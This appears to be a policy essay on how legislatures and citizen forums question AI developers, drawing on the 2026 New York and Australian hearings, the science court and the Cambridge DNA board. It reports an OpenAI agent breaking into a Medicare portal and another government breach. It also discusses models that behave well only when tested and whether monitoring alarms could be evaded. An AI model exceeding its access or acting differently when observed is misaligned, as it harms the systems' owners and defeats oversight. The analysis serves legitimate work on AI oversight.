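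The New York City Council had more power over its witnesses but much less over AI. It can investigate matters that affect the city and legislate within its own powers, as Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* points out, but it can't regulate the industry nationally. Gioino's *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had called Altman and other company heads to the hearing on 5 October. The companies sent less senior people, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after Menin threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Three of the four company witnesses worked on policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities.

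None of the four would put a number on the risk of catastrophe, which Menin called "troubling at best". But Dwyer, OpenAI's witness, said companies should not train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). This standard is more useful to a legislator than a percentage, because she can ask to see the case for a particular model. Menin also asked the companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside safety test, EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York* reported. That promise would mean little if the company itself decided what counts as failing.

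SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to testify only after the council threatened to go to court. On 16 October its head of global government affairs, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video that the company focused on safety. A former employee, Devin Kim, told the same committee that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Menin said she had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to generate sexualised images with her own face in seconds. She called the company's testimony "not credible", according to EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*. This came closer to cross-examination than most of what happened on 5 October, because Menin had a specific claim that she could test quickly, which nobody can do with a claim about losing control of future AI.

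The New York City Council was considering ten bills when SpaceXAI testified, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. One would fine companies $25,000 each time they deployed a system without the required outside validation, as Expansión's *Elon Musk al estrado* (2026) reported. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines.

### What OpenAI told the Australian parliament

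Both houses of Australia's parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Committees of this type investigate a specific issue and report on it (MLex, *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia*, 2026). The opposition had proposed the inquiry and the government backed it, so neither side could easily dismiss the result as the other's project.

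The timetable for submissions was tight. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that the public had 16 working days to respond to 14 terms of reference. It also raised the suspicion that the two major parties had already agreed on the findings, but offered no evidence of this. The deadline, 14 September, passed before the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Submissions that met the deadline could therefore hardly have discussed the case that came to dominate the inquiry.

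The Australian committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined, and the committee has little practical power to compel someone in California to appear. He sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that OpenAI had learned of the June breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address.

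Members asked Kwon why nobody had contacted ministers at once. He said that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to tell, which he admitted was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Only OpenAI could explain why the warning came late. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI was re-examining its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, and that it had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. He said the company would support compulsory disclosure of incidents, a statement Australian legislators can quote if OpenAI later lobbies against such a rule.

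Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Committee members could ask how the search worked, but they would need an evaluator with access to the transcripts to find out whether it had missed anything.

Documents later showed how the government handled OpenAI's notification, which Kwon was in no position to describe. On 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Senator Fatima Payman had requested. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Word reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials nine days after the notification. So OpenAI caused most of the delay, but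 the government added to it. A committee that relied on the company's testimony alone would have had little reason to recommend that the government change how it handles that inbox.

On 12 October, before the committee released its final report, its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to the prime minister. They wanted independent auditors to have access to company systems and frontier developers to report incidents promptly, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. On 10 November the government announced mandatory standards along these lines and a new AI safety regulator to enforce them. The final report followed with 46 recommendations, including giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. Neither the government's measures nor the committee's recommendations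 are law yet.

It is hard to say how much of this the hearing caused, because the government had already planned legislation on frontier models and the breach would have put it under pressure anyway. The committee was also less specific on some subjects. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomed the report's support for public computing facilities but objected that it offered no concrete way to pay for them.

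Still, the government acted much faster than it had on an earlier inquiry. A Senate committee on AI published its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about 17 months later, in April 2026. That committee also had less information from companies. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that it complained of the technology companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions. The chair of another Senate hearing, in 2025, said OpenAI did not reply to an invitation to attend, Startup Daily reported. By October 2026, OpenAI had a reason to attend because it had an embarrassing incident to explain. Legislators may find it much harder to get candid answers about dangers that have not yet led to a scandal.

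### Technical disputes in five-minute turns

Legislators can more easily get a company to admit what went wrong than find out whether its remedy works. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The quick warning to New South Wales suggests that the alarm caught one breach, but legislators can't tell from that how many breaches it missed.

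Suppose OpenAI staged 200 forbidden connections and the alarm caught 190 of them, or 95%. At that rate, if agents attempted 1,000 such connections in a year, the alarm would miss about 50, and more if the real attempts were harder to spot than the staged ones. A legislator would have to ask how many tests there were, who designed them and whether a model could learn to avoid the alarm. Each answer would raise another question. If each member had five minutes, she would probably run out of time, and the next member might ask about a different subject, such as copyright.

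New York's hearing on 5 October had the same problem on a larger scale. It lasted nearly ten hours, and the council had scheduled 14 panels, which allowed about 43 minutes per panel. If all 51 members had questioned every panel, each member would have had less than a minute per panel, including the answers.

Short speaking turns also favor memorable lines. When Menin asked how to weigh safety against the race with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, answered that misaligned AI is "everyone's adversary". That line does not address how China would react to American restrictions.

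Legislators sometimes use hearings to send political messages. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied transcripts of House committee hearings for *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) and found that members with little power to legislate did this more, such as those in the minority party when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. Members of a city council that can't regulate the training of AI models may face a similar temptation, though Park did not study cities.

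One simple remedy is to let one well-prepared member, or a staff lawyer, question a witness for half an hour. A committee could also send technical questions in writing a month ahead and use the hearing to follow up on evasive answers, or ask both sides of a dispute to agree beforehand on what they disagree about. Members would then learn which claims rest on tests and which on judgement, though these steps would not settle whether future safeguards will hold.

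### Who gets invited

Whoever chooses the witnesses partly decides what legislators learn. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They found that some kinds of witness provide more analytical information than others, and that political and institutional conditions affect which witnesses a committee invites. A witness list therefore can't be treated as a fair sample of experts.

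Companies also reach legislators outside the hearing room. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. The figure includes critics of the industry, and it doesn't show that lobbyists picked any witnesses. But a legislator who has met a company's staff several times before a hearing may already frame the issue as the staff do.

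The law professor Ari Waldman makes the more basic objection that policymakers privilege technical experts on weak grounds. In earlier work he examined the mostly unstated reasons for doing so and found many incoherent or biased. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (Waldman, 2026) he argues that people who know how to build a technology often know only a small part of the policy problem it creates.

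His main example comes from the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where rain brought down radioactive caesium after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Government physicists expected the soil to bind the caesium, so they advised a three-week ban on moving and slaughtering sheep. But they had relied on studies of alkaline clay, and in Cumbria's wet, acidic peat the caesium kept circulating. For an experiment, the scientists also fenced in sheep that normally roam the hills, although farmers warned that this would ruin the results. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

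Waldman draws three lessons. Advice passes through institutions with their own interests, and experts may play down their uncertainty so that they continue to be consulted. Problems involving technology need several kinds of expertise, including that of the people affected. Because some uncertainty can't be removed, policymakers should lean towards caution.

Waldman chose his cases because the experts failed, so the cases can't show how often technical advice goes wrong. The Cumbrian mistake was also partly scientific, and someone who knew about peat might have caught it. That is a better argument for inviting more kinds of expert than for discounting those already invited. His third lesson needs further argument, because delaying a useful technology can also do harm.

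One objection to Waldman is that legislators need witnesses who know the systems. A musician could tell the Australian committee how AI was affecting her income, but not why an agent had broken into Medicare's portal. Waldman accepts much of this. He says that setting a danger zone for a nuclear test requires nuclear physicists, but not only them. The New York hearing suggests that committees sometimes hear too little technical expertise from the companies. Three of the four company witnesses were there because of their policy jobs, and an engineer might have given the council more precise answers about the safeguards.

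Legislators could also employ their own experts. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose until 1995, when it cut the office's funding. Such advisers can't examine a company's internal work unless they are given access, but they can tell a member before the hearing which answers would be evasive.

### Public and closed sessions

Witnesses may say things in a closed session that they won't say in public. An employee may fear for her job, and a company can't safely describe an unrepaired weakness where hackers might hear. Chen reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026) that Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Members also have less reason to perform when there are no cameras.

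Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his communications with Californian lawmakers about an AI safety bill, and he called it intimidation. Kwon, the OpenAI executive who later apologised in Sydney, denied this and said the company was looking for conflicts of interest connected with its lawsuit against Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Whoever is right, the dispute might make researchers hesitate to write to legislators.

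However, if a company tells senators in private that its safeguards work, outside researchers can't point out flaws, and voters can't tell whether the senators questioned the claim. A witness can also tell senators one thing in private and give the public a more optimistic account. The same concern applies to the private Senate briefing that Sanders arranged in September 2026, even though the witnesses he had lined up were mostly warning about AI. Senators who hear only one side in private miss the corrections the other side would have offered.

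The Australian committee's final report recommends barring regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they find. This approach could encourage some candour without full secrecy. Legislators could apply it to hearings by taking evidence on unrepaired weaknesses in private, then publishing the transcript once the company has fixed them. They would have to set the publication date at the start, because a company that could decide when a weakness counted as fixed might keep its testimony secret indefinitely.

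## The science court and the Cambridge citizens' board

A legislator with five minutes per witness can't find out whether a safety test works, and nobody at a hearing has to rule on it. Two procedures from the 1960s and 1970s were designed to allow more time for such disputes and to require an answer. In the science court, scientists from neighbouring fields would have made the ruling. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city asked eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to judge a dispute about genetic research.

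### Kantrowitz's proposal

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. It was meant for "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political choices and can't wait until scientists agree. Governments usually took such questions to advisory committees. According to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010), Kantrowitz objected that committee members often arrived with fixed ideas and weren't publicly accountable. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, have different people argue and judge each case, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges.

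President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as chair, which published a more detailed version in 1976. The procedure had six steps:

1. The organisers choose an issue on which the government has to decide, and pick out the factual questions.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court selects a "case manager" for each, much as an agency selects a contractor.
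3. Each case manager submits a list of factual statements. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer to advise them, asks the other side to accept or challenge each one.
4. The referee tries to settle the challenged statements by mediation, often by changing their wording.
5. The case managers argue over the remaining statements in public and cross-examine each other. At least three judges listen, all of them established scientists in fields next to the one in dispute.
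6. The judges publish the statements both sides accepted, their rulings on the others, and the points they could not decide for lack of evidence. They may suggest research that would help.

The judges would say nothing about policy. Garfield's *Contemplating a Science Court* gives the example of a missile shield in space. The court could rule on whether engineers could build one and how its cost compared with the alternatives, but not on whether the country should deploy it.

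The task force hoped to give policymakers a credible technical basis for urgent decisions, but it wrote in its report, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". The law professor Thomas Field (2000) quotes this passage in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*.

### What happened when people tried it

About 250 people came to a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as the proposal's most famous critic but ended up endorsing an experiment. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed one too. Both presidential candidates had supported the principle, but Jimmy Carter's new administration had other priorities, and the national experiment never took place.

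The science court came closest to a full test in a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota. The state's governor suggested a science court in 1977, and a mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents. The two sides still had not agreed on a procedure by the spring of 1978, so there was no hearing. Critics called this proof that the idea would never work, and Kantrowitz answered that nobody had tried it. He also claimed two successes, though as the proposal's main advocate he was not a neutral judge of them. He said the threat of a science court had made experts discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to compare fusion reactors.

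Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had thought of a similar procedure independently and sat on the task force, tested the referee's job in another dispute about power lines, in New York State. Two scientists, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, argued that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous, and four experts disagreed. Becker and Marino's first list said that:

- the fields can cause biological effects in people;
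- such effects are likely;
- nobody can show that the likely effects are harmless.

Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, explain what was wrong with this list. To refute the first claim, an opponent would have to prove that the fields have no effect of any kind on anyone. "Likely" has no defined threshold, and refuting the last claim would again require proving that something doesn't exist, so similar claims could be made against a harmless product such as apple juice.

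Mazur passed the other experts' criticisms back, and Becker and Marino rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behaviour, and heart and nerve function. They named measurements for each, so a study comparing the two groups could refute the claim. One opponent objected that after a negative result Becker and Marino could always name new measurements. Two others found the list specific enough to say that they disagreed with it. The exchange also corrected Becker and Marino's mistaken belief that one of the experts considered any biological effect impossible.

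The experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to go further. One feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve. Two of the three people who wrote this account were parties to the dispute, although they frankly describe the faults in their own list.

Kantrowitz also ran hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the hearings resembled college seminars more than trials and that most of the audience seemed to find them educational. No official had to act on the results, so the hearings are weak evidence of how a science court would handle a dispute in which someone stood to lose a lot of money.

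One trial did have a client, the World Bank. The Federation of American Scientists organised it to inform the bank about a policy related to global warming. Robert Kates writes in *Science Court* that he had thought Kantrowitz's idea worth trying but came away from taking part "much discouraged", and he mentions the court's litigious, adversarial nature. This is one participant's impression, but he had started out well disposed to the idea.

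Kantrowitz blamed politicians for the lack of a permanent court. He thought they wanted to keep stating the facts as it suited them and would not help create an institution they might be unable to control. Mazur's explanation applies to more than politicians. In every trial he knew of, the side losing the policy dispute wanted to take part and the side winning it had to be pressed to. A science court that can't compel anyone to attend will therefore often have only one side taking part. Mazur added that by the 1990s environmental groups had become established lobbies, so technical disputes looked more orderly and fewer people saw a need for a new institution. He recommended keeping science courts in universities.

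### Objections and replies

Critics most often objected that facts and values don't separate cleanly. The physicist Barry Casper pointed out that someone must choose which factual questions matter, usually on the basis of values. Mazur replied that only blatant policy preferences need to be removed from the statements, and that values shared by every side can stay in harmlessly. He said that separating the questions had never been a serious problem in practice. People could ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made the neighbours ill without first agreeing on what to do for them. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try".

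Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, makes a more specific objection, drawn from research on toxic substances. By convention, researchers call a difference between two groups statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the figure is 6%, the study counts as negative, though Mazur and his co-authors admit that such a result can still point clearly to a danger. Cranor argues that the right cut-off depends on the purpose. A journal should be strict to keep false claims out of the literature, but a health agency may reasonably act on weaker evidence to avoid missing a poison. A panel that reports "no significant effect" has therefore made part of the policy decision by choosing a cut-off.

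The judges could avoid this by publishing the size of the effect and the uncertainty, and leaving the cut-off to others. Cranor replies that a report with all the policy judgements taken out would be nearly unintelligible to non-experts. That seems too pessimistic for simple results, since most people can understand that a test missed one case in ten. But it's a fair worry about tumour counts in rats, where even specialists need assumptions to draw conclusions about people.

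Other critics thought that adversaries would exaggerate. Lawyers try to win, and the rules of a trial protect fairness at least as much as accuracy. In Mazur's experience, opposing experts disagreed less than they had supposed once they had to answer each other point by point. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to expect anyone who addresses the public on policy to be ready to answer questions from expert opponents, which would make exaggeration riskier. Kates's disappointment counts against them both. But Mazur's best-documented success came from letters passed through a referee, without a public contest, so refereed letters may be worth keeping even if the courtroom format isn't.

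The name "science court" made the third worry worse. Critics imagined a supreme court of science and compared it to the trial of Galileo. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin expected readers to ignore the qualifications in a ruling and treat it as final. Others feared that scientists with minority views would lose their funding. Kantrowitz answered that a ruling is only an interim statement, and that the most important thing to publish is what scientists do not yet know.

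Mazur went further and dropped the judges. In his trials, the few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones that the existing data could not settle. Judges would only have ruled them "not answerable", so he thought a referee and two lists, of agreed and disputed statements, would be enough. But without judges, the side that is already winning would have even less reason to take part. Field suggests that a third party with the power to declare the evidence inadequate may be needed to get defenders of the status quo to participate. A ruling of "not answerable" is also useful when a company or its critics have been telling legislators that the answer is obvious.

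### Citizens as judges

If facts and values can't be fully separated, the reason for having scientists judge is less clear. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), keeps Kantrowitz's adversarial hearing but replaces the scientist judges with a jury of citizens. Experts with different views argue over a policy question and examine each other's claims. The citizens then judge the question as a whole, including how much uncertainty is tolerable. Pamuk values cross-examination because it exposes assumptions and gaps that a committee's agreed advice may hide.

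Her version answers Casper and Cranor better than Kantrowitz did, since nobody has to pretend that the cut-off is purely scientific. But it brings back Brewer's worry that jurors who can't assess a method may side with the better speaker. A referee's list of agreed statements would help by leaving jurors fewer technical points to decide.

A class at the University of Minnesota has held something like Pamuk's court since 2018. Undergraduates research a question, such as federal investment in nuclear power, and argue both sides before a jury of local volunteers, according to Undark's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* (2024). One juror said he trusted the students because they seemed impartial. Real expert witnesses on AI risk mostly have a stake in the outcome, so a jury would find it harder to decide whom to trust.

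### The Cambridge board

Citizens in Cambridge had already judged a real scientific dispute in 1976. Biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, and Harvard wanted a laboratory for experiments that required the second-highest level of containment. Opponents, some of them Harvard and MIT scientists, feared that dangerous microbes might escape. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a special hearing that June. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", he said, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. The council asked the universities to suspend the riskier experiments, and the city appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether those experiments should proceed.

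The board's eight members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor, a social worker, a community activist and an academic who studied science policy. The city manager picked them, so they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents, and several were already familiar with technical argument. They met twice a week through the autumn and put in more than 100 hours. Harvard and MIT scientists explained the experiments to them, and the board heard from both supporters and opponents. In November it held a mock trial in which scientists from both sides argued and cross-examined each other, with the board as the jury.

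In January 1977 the members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal safety guidelines, with extra conditions. The universities would have to train staff, check the purity of their bacteria, and try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in laboratory workers. The city would set up its own biohazards committee. In February the council passed an ordinance similar to these recommendations. It required regular laboratory inspections and banned experiments in the highest-risk class.

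The board accepted the scientists' case that the work could be safe, but also asked how anyone would know if it wasn't. Monitoring the workers is a good example, because people don't need training in genetics to see that a laboratory should check for a failure even if its scientists say it won't happen.

It's harder to say whether the board was right. The epidemics that opponents feared did not happen, and federal officials later relaxed their rules, so some of the precautions were probably unnecessary. But nobody knew that in 1977, and the drawback was a delay of some months. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so we can safely conclude only that the ordinance did not drive the industry out.

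### The scientists' own meeting

The federal guidelines that the board examined came from scientists. In 1974 a group led by the biologist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and most complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, almost all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each class to a level of containment, from ordinary precautions to sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded, based mainly on these recommendations.

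The participants at Asilomar could judge whether a containment method would work, and they wrote a scheme that the Cambridge board could not have written. They also deserve credit for restraining their own research before anyone had been hurt.

The scientists at Asilomar decided how much risk their neighbours would bear, and their careers depended on the research. A statement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), written in the first person plural, said that researchers could hardly trust themselves to be altruistic about their own work and asked for reviewers from other fields. None of the places that held a local inquiry, among them Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, simply adopted the scientists' rules. Cambridge built on those rules, so its board is best seen as a check on expert self-regulation rather than a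 substitute for it.

### An AI question before a science court

Much of the dispute about safeguards depends on whether current tests can detect a model that behaves well only when observed. If they can't, Astra's clean record in OpenAI's simulated hacking tasks is little evidence of what it will do in use.

The referee would first reject each side's preferred wording. A critic of the tests might file "No test can prove that a model isn't hiding something". That is true of every model, including harmless ones, and it has the same fault as Becker and Marino's first list. A developer might file "Our tests are robust", which is too vague to disprove. After a few exchanges, the lists might look like this.

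| Claim | Filed by | Evidence that side would owe | What the judges could rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our tests catch at least 90% of models that another team has secretly trained to misbehave when they see no sign of a test, and wrongly flag at most 10% of ordinary models | Developer | A blind trial in which the testers don't know which models are which | True or false, for the kinds of hidden behaviour in the trial |
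| This model can tell our tests from ordinary use | Critic | A mixture of test and real conversations that the model sorts clearly better than by guessing | True or false, for this model and these tests |
| This model breaks its rules more often when testers remove the signs of a test | Critic | Results on the same tasks with and without those signs | True or false, for these tasks |
| The tests will still work on much more capable models | Developer | Results from such models, or a well-tested theory of how hidden behaviour develops | No ruling, for lack of evidence |
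| The tests are good enough to allow a release | Developer | None, because this is a policy claim | The referee strikes it out |

The critic would need access to the model to prepare evidence for either of her claims, so the court would need the power to grant that access. She would also need both claims to make her case, because a model might recognise a test and still behave the same way.

Suppose the blind trial found that the tests catch exactly 90% of models with hidden bad behaviour and wrongly flag 10% of ordinary ones. A legislator would probably also want to know how likely a model that passes is to have hidden bad behaviour, which depends on how common such models are. If 10 in every 1,000 models have it, the tests miss 1 of them and pass 891 of the 990 ordinary ones, so about 0.1% of the models that pass have hidden bad behaviour. If 500 in every 1,000 have it, the tests miss 50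 and pass 450 ordinary ones, so the share is 10%. The judges could vouch for the tests' error rates but not for either share, because the trial used models that somebody had altered on purpose and so didn't measure how common hidden bad behaviour is. Hidden behaviour that arises by accident in training may also be harder to find.

If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts its true rate of misbehaviour below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. The two sides dispute that assumption, and running ten times as many tests of the same kind would not help settle it.

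Statisticians and computer security specialists could serve as judges, since they know how tests fail and have not necessarily built the models. Cranor's objection would apply again to the 90% figure, because a 10% miss rate may be fine for a chatbot that sells shoes but intolerable for an agent that can break into hospital computer systems. The judges should report the miss rate without deciding what rate is acceptable.

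Much of the benefit would come before any ruling. Each side would have to say in advance which result would count against it. *Teams of Rivals*, in American Scientist, describes the same rule for adversarial collaborations such as the forecasters' project. If nobody had run the blind trial yet, legislators could at least see from the list of disputed claims which experiment to fund.

### Where the comparison with DNA research fails

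Issues in Science and Technology presents Cambridge as a model for democratic oversight of AI, but concedes that no historical case fits perfectly. The Cambridge case differs greatly from AI in several respects.

The laboratories were in Cambridge, so the city council could inspect them, and residents would have been among the first people exposed to an escaped microbe. An AI developer can train a model in one country, run it in another and harm people in a third. A city board would have little power over such a developer and would represent few of the people at risk, so a citizens' board for AI would have to be at least national.

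DNA research also moved more slowly than AI development. Two years passed between Asilomar and the Cambridge ordinance, and the experiments could wait. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that the run would stay on hold. A board that met twice a week would have met about three times in those ten days. It could still set conditions in advance for a whole class of training runs, as Cambridge did for experiments, but it would have to revise them often.

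Far less money was at stake in 1976 than in AI today. Most of the researchers worked at universities on public grants, so the government could impose rules through its funding. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so nobody had a stake comparable to Greg Brockman's in OpenAI. Mazur says the winning side avoids a science court, and AI developers have much more to lose by attending one than Harvard did. They also hold most of the evidence, whereas the Cambridge board could ask rival biologists at the same university whether an experiment was as safe as its supporters said.

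## How citizen forums on AI choose and question experts

In Cambridge, the city manager picked the eight residents who judged the dispute about DNA research. Organisers of citizen forums now usually draw members by lottery, and more than 1,000 such forums have taken place worldwide (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, 2026). A lottery stops officials from hand-picking members, but someone still has to word the question, choose the experts and run the discussion, and each of these can bias the result.

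Two recent assemblies dealt with AI. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne. In May and June 2026, residents of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, met over three weekends to advise the county council on its own use of AI.

### Who asks the question

The Swiss assembly was the idea of the EPFL AI Center, which organised it with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with a foundation, according to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Members could choose which issues to work on, so the organisers had little chance to exclude unwelcome answers by wording the question a certain way. But the centre had an interest in the outcome. One of the members' 20 proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. Members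 might have proposed this anyway, since universities were the most trusted AI developers in the organisers' earlier survey, but an organiser without an AI laboratory would have avoided doubt about its influence.

After journalists revealed that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy, two council members in Snohomish County sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. Five foundations funded the assembly, and the non-profit Civic Genius ran it. According to the National Civic League's announcement, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the question was how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient".

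That wording assumes that the county should use AI, which some members opposed. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes their surprise at a list of tools already in use, including licence plate cameras and a program that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask. One member asked "why are we here" if the county already uses these. When others raised the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the topic. A few members then wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The facilitators had a reasonable defence, because time was short and they wanted to focus on what the county controls. They could have avoided some of the conflict by showing the question to critics of AI before settling the wording.

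Members can also change the programme later. The government chose the topic for Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss (2022–23). Parliament formally set up the assembly and then left the decisions to it. The chair, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026), recalls in *Reflections from the Chair* that she added a session on the legal rights of nature because members asked for one.

### Drawing the members

Most lotteries have two stages. Organisers write to a large random sample of addresses, then draw the members from the people who volunteer. In the second draw they adjust each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group resembles the population. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 (about 2.5% of those invited) were willing to attend all four days.

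| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more likely to volunteer and right-wing people less likely, and the second draw partly corrected for this. Such a draw can correct only for traits that the organisers measure and use. People who give up two weekends to discuss AI may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than neighbours of the same age and education. The Swiss questionnaire had asked how people felt about AI, so the organisers could have balanced the group on that too, but the targets they describe cover age, sex, education and political leaning.

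Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters in Snohomish and delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It paid members $500 for about 40 hours and provided childcare, which helps people who could not otherwise afford to attend. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that the organisers selected 40 residents, 32 came on the first day and 29 voted at the end, so New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* is wrong to say that 40 deliberated over three weekends. Losing more than a quarter of the group can undo the balance the lottery achieved, so organisers should keep reserve members ready.

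Some forums do not choose their members by lottery. In 2026 the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reported on a one-day assembly of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Many of them would have known more about AI than a randomly chosen group, but they had more professional interests to protect. The participants recommended that the UK set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members drawn by lottery.

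### Briefing material

Members usually receive written background as well as testimony. Whoever writes the background decides which examples come first and how much space each gets. Readers may treat extinction as an afterthought if a booklet on AI opens with fake videos and job losses, or see those harms as trivial if it opens with extinction. The simplest safeguard is to have people from opposing sides check the draft and to print any disagreement they can't resolve. In Ireland, members could also read submissions from outside groups, which the assembly later published.

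Organisers increasingly consider using AI to prepare material for forum members. Chwalisz and colleagues see a benefit in using it to turn long documents into podcasts or videos, but warn against letting it weigh the arguments for the members. Forums on AI have an extra reason to be careful, because the members might be judging the developer of the model that writes their summaries. The Swiss members worked without AI.

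### Choosing the experts

The choice of experts probably matters more than any other step. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, cite research which found that the information members receive influences their opinions more than anything else. They rank five ways to choose witnesses, from worst to best:

1. The body that commissioned the forum recommends them.
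2. An oversight panel recommends them.
3. The members decide how to find and select them.
4. The members choose from a list of people who have agreed to appear.
5. The members decide for themselves whom to approach.

The ranking reflects a worry that experts and officials who pick the witnesses also decide what the discussion is about. But members new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, or may pick witnesses who share their opinions. Two citizens' juries on nuclear fuel in South Australia in 2016 used a compromise. Jurors on the first chose from 85 people who had made submissions to a public inquiry. For the second, stakeholders suggested 160 names and the jurors added 40. An advisory board with members from both camps could choose the first day's witnesses for a forum on AI risk, and the forum's members could call others once they know which questions remain unanswered.

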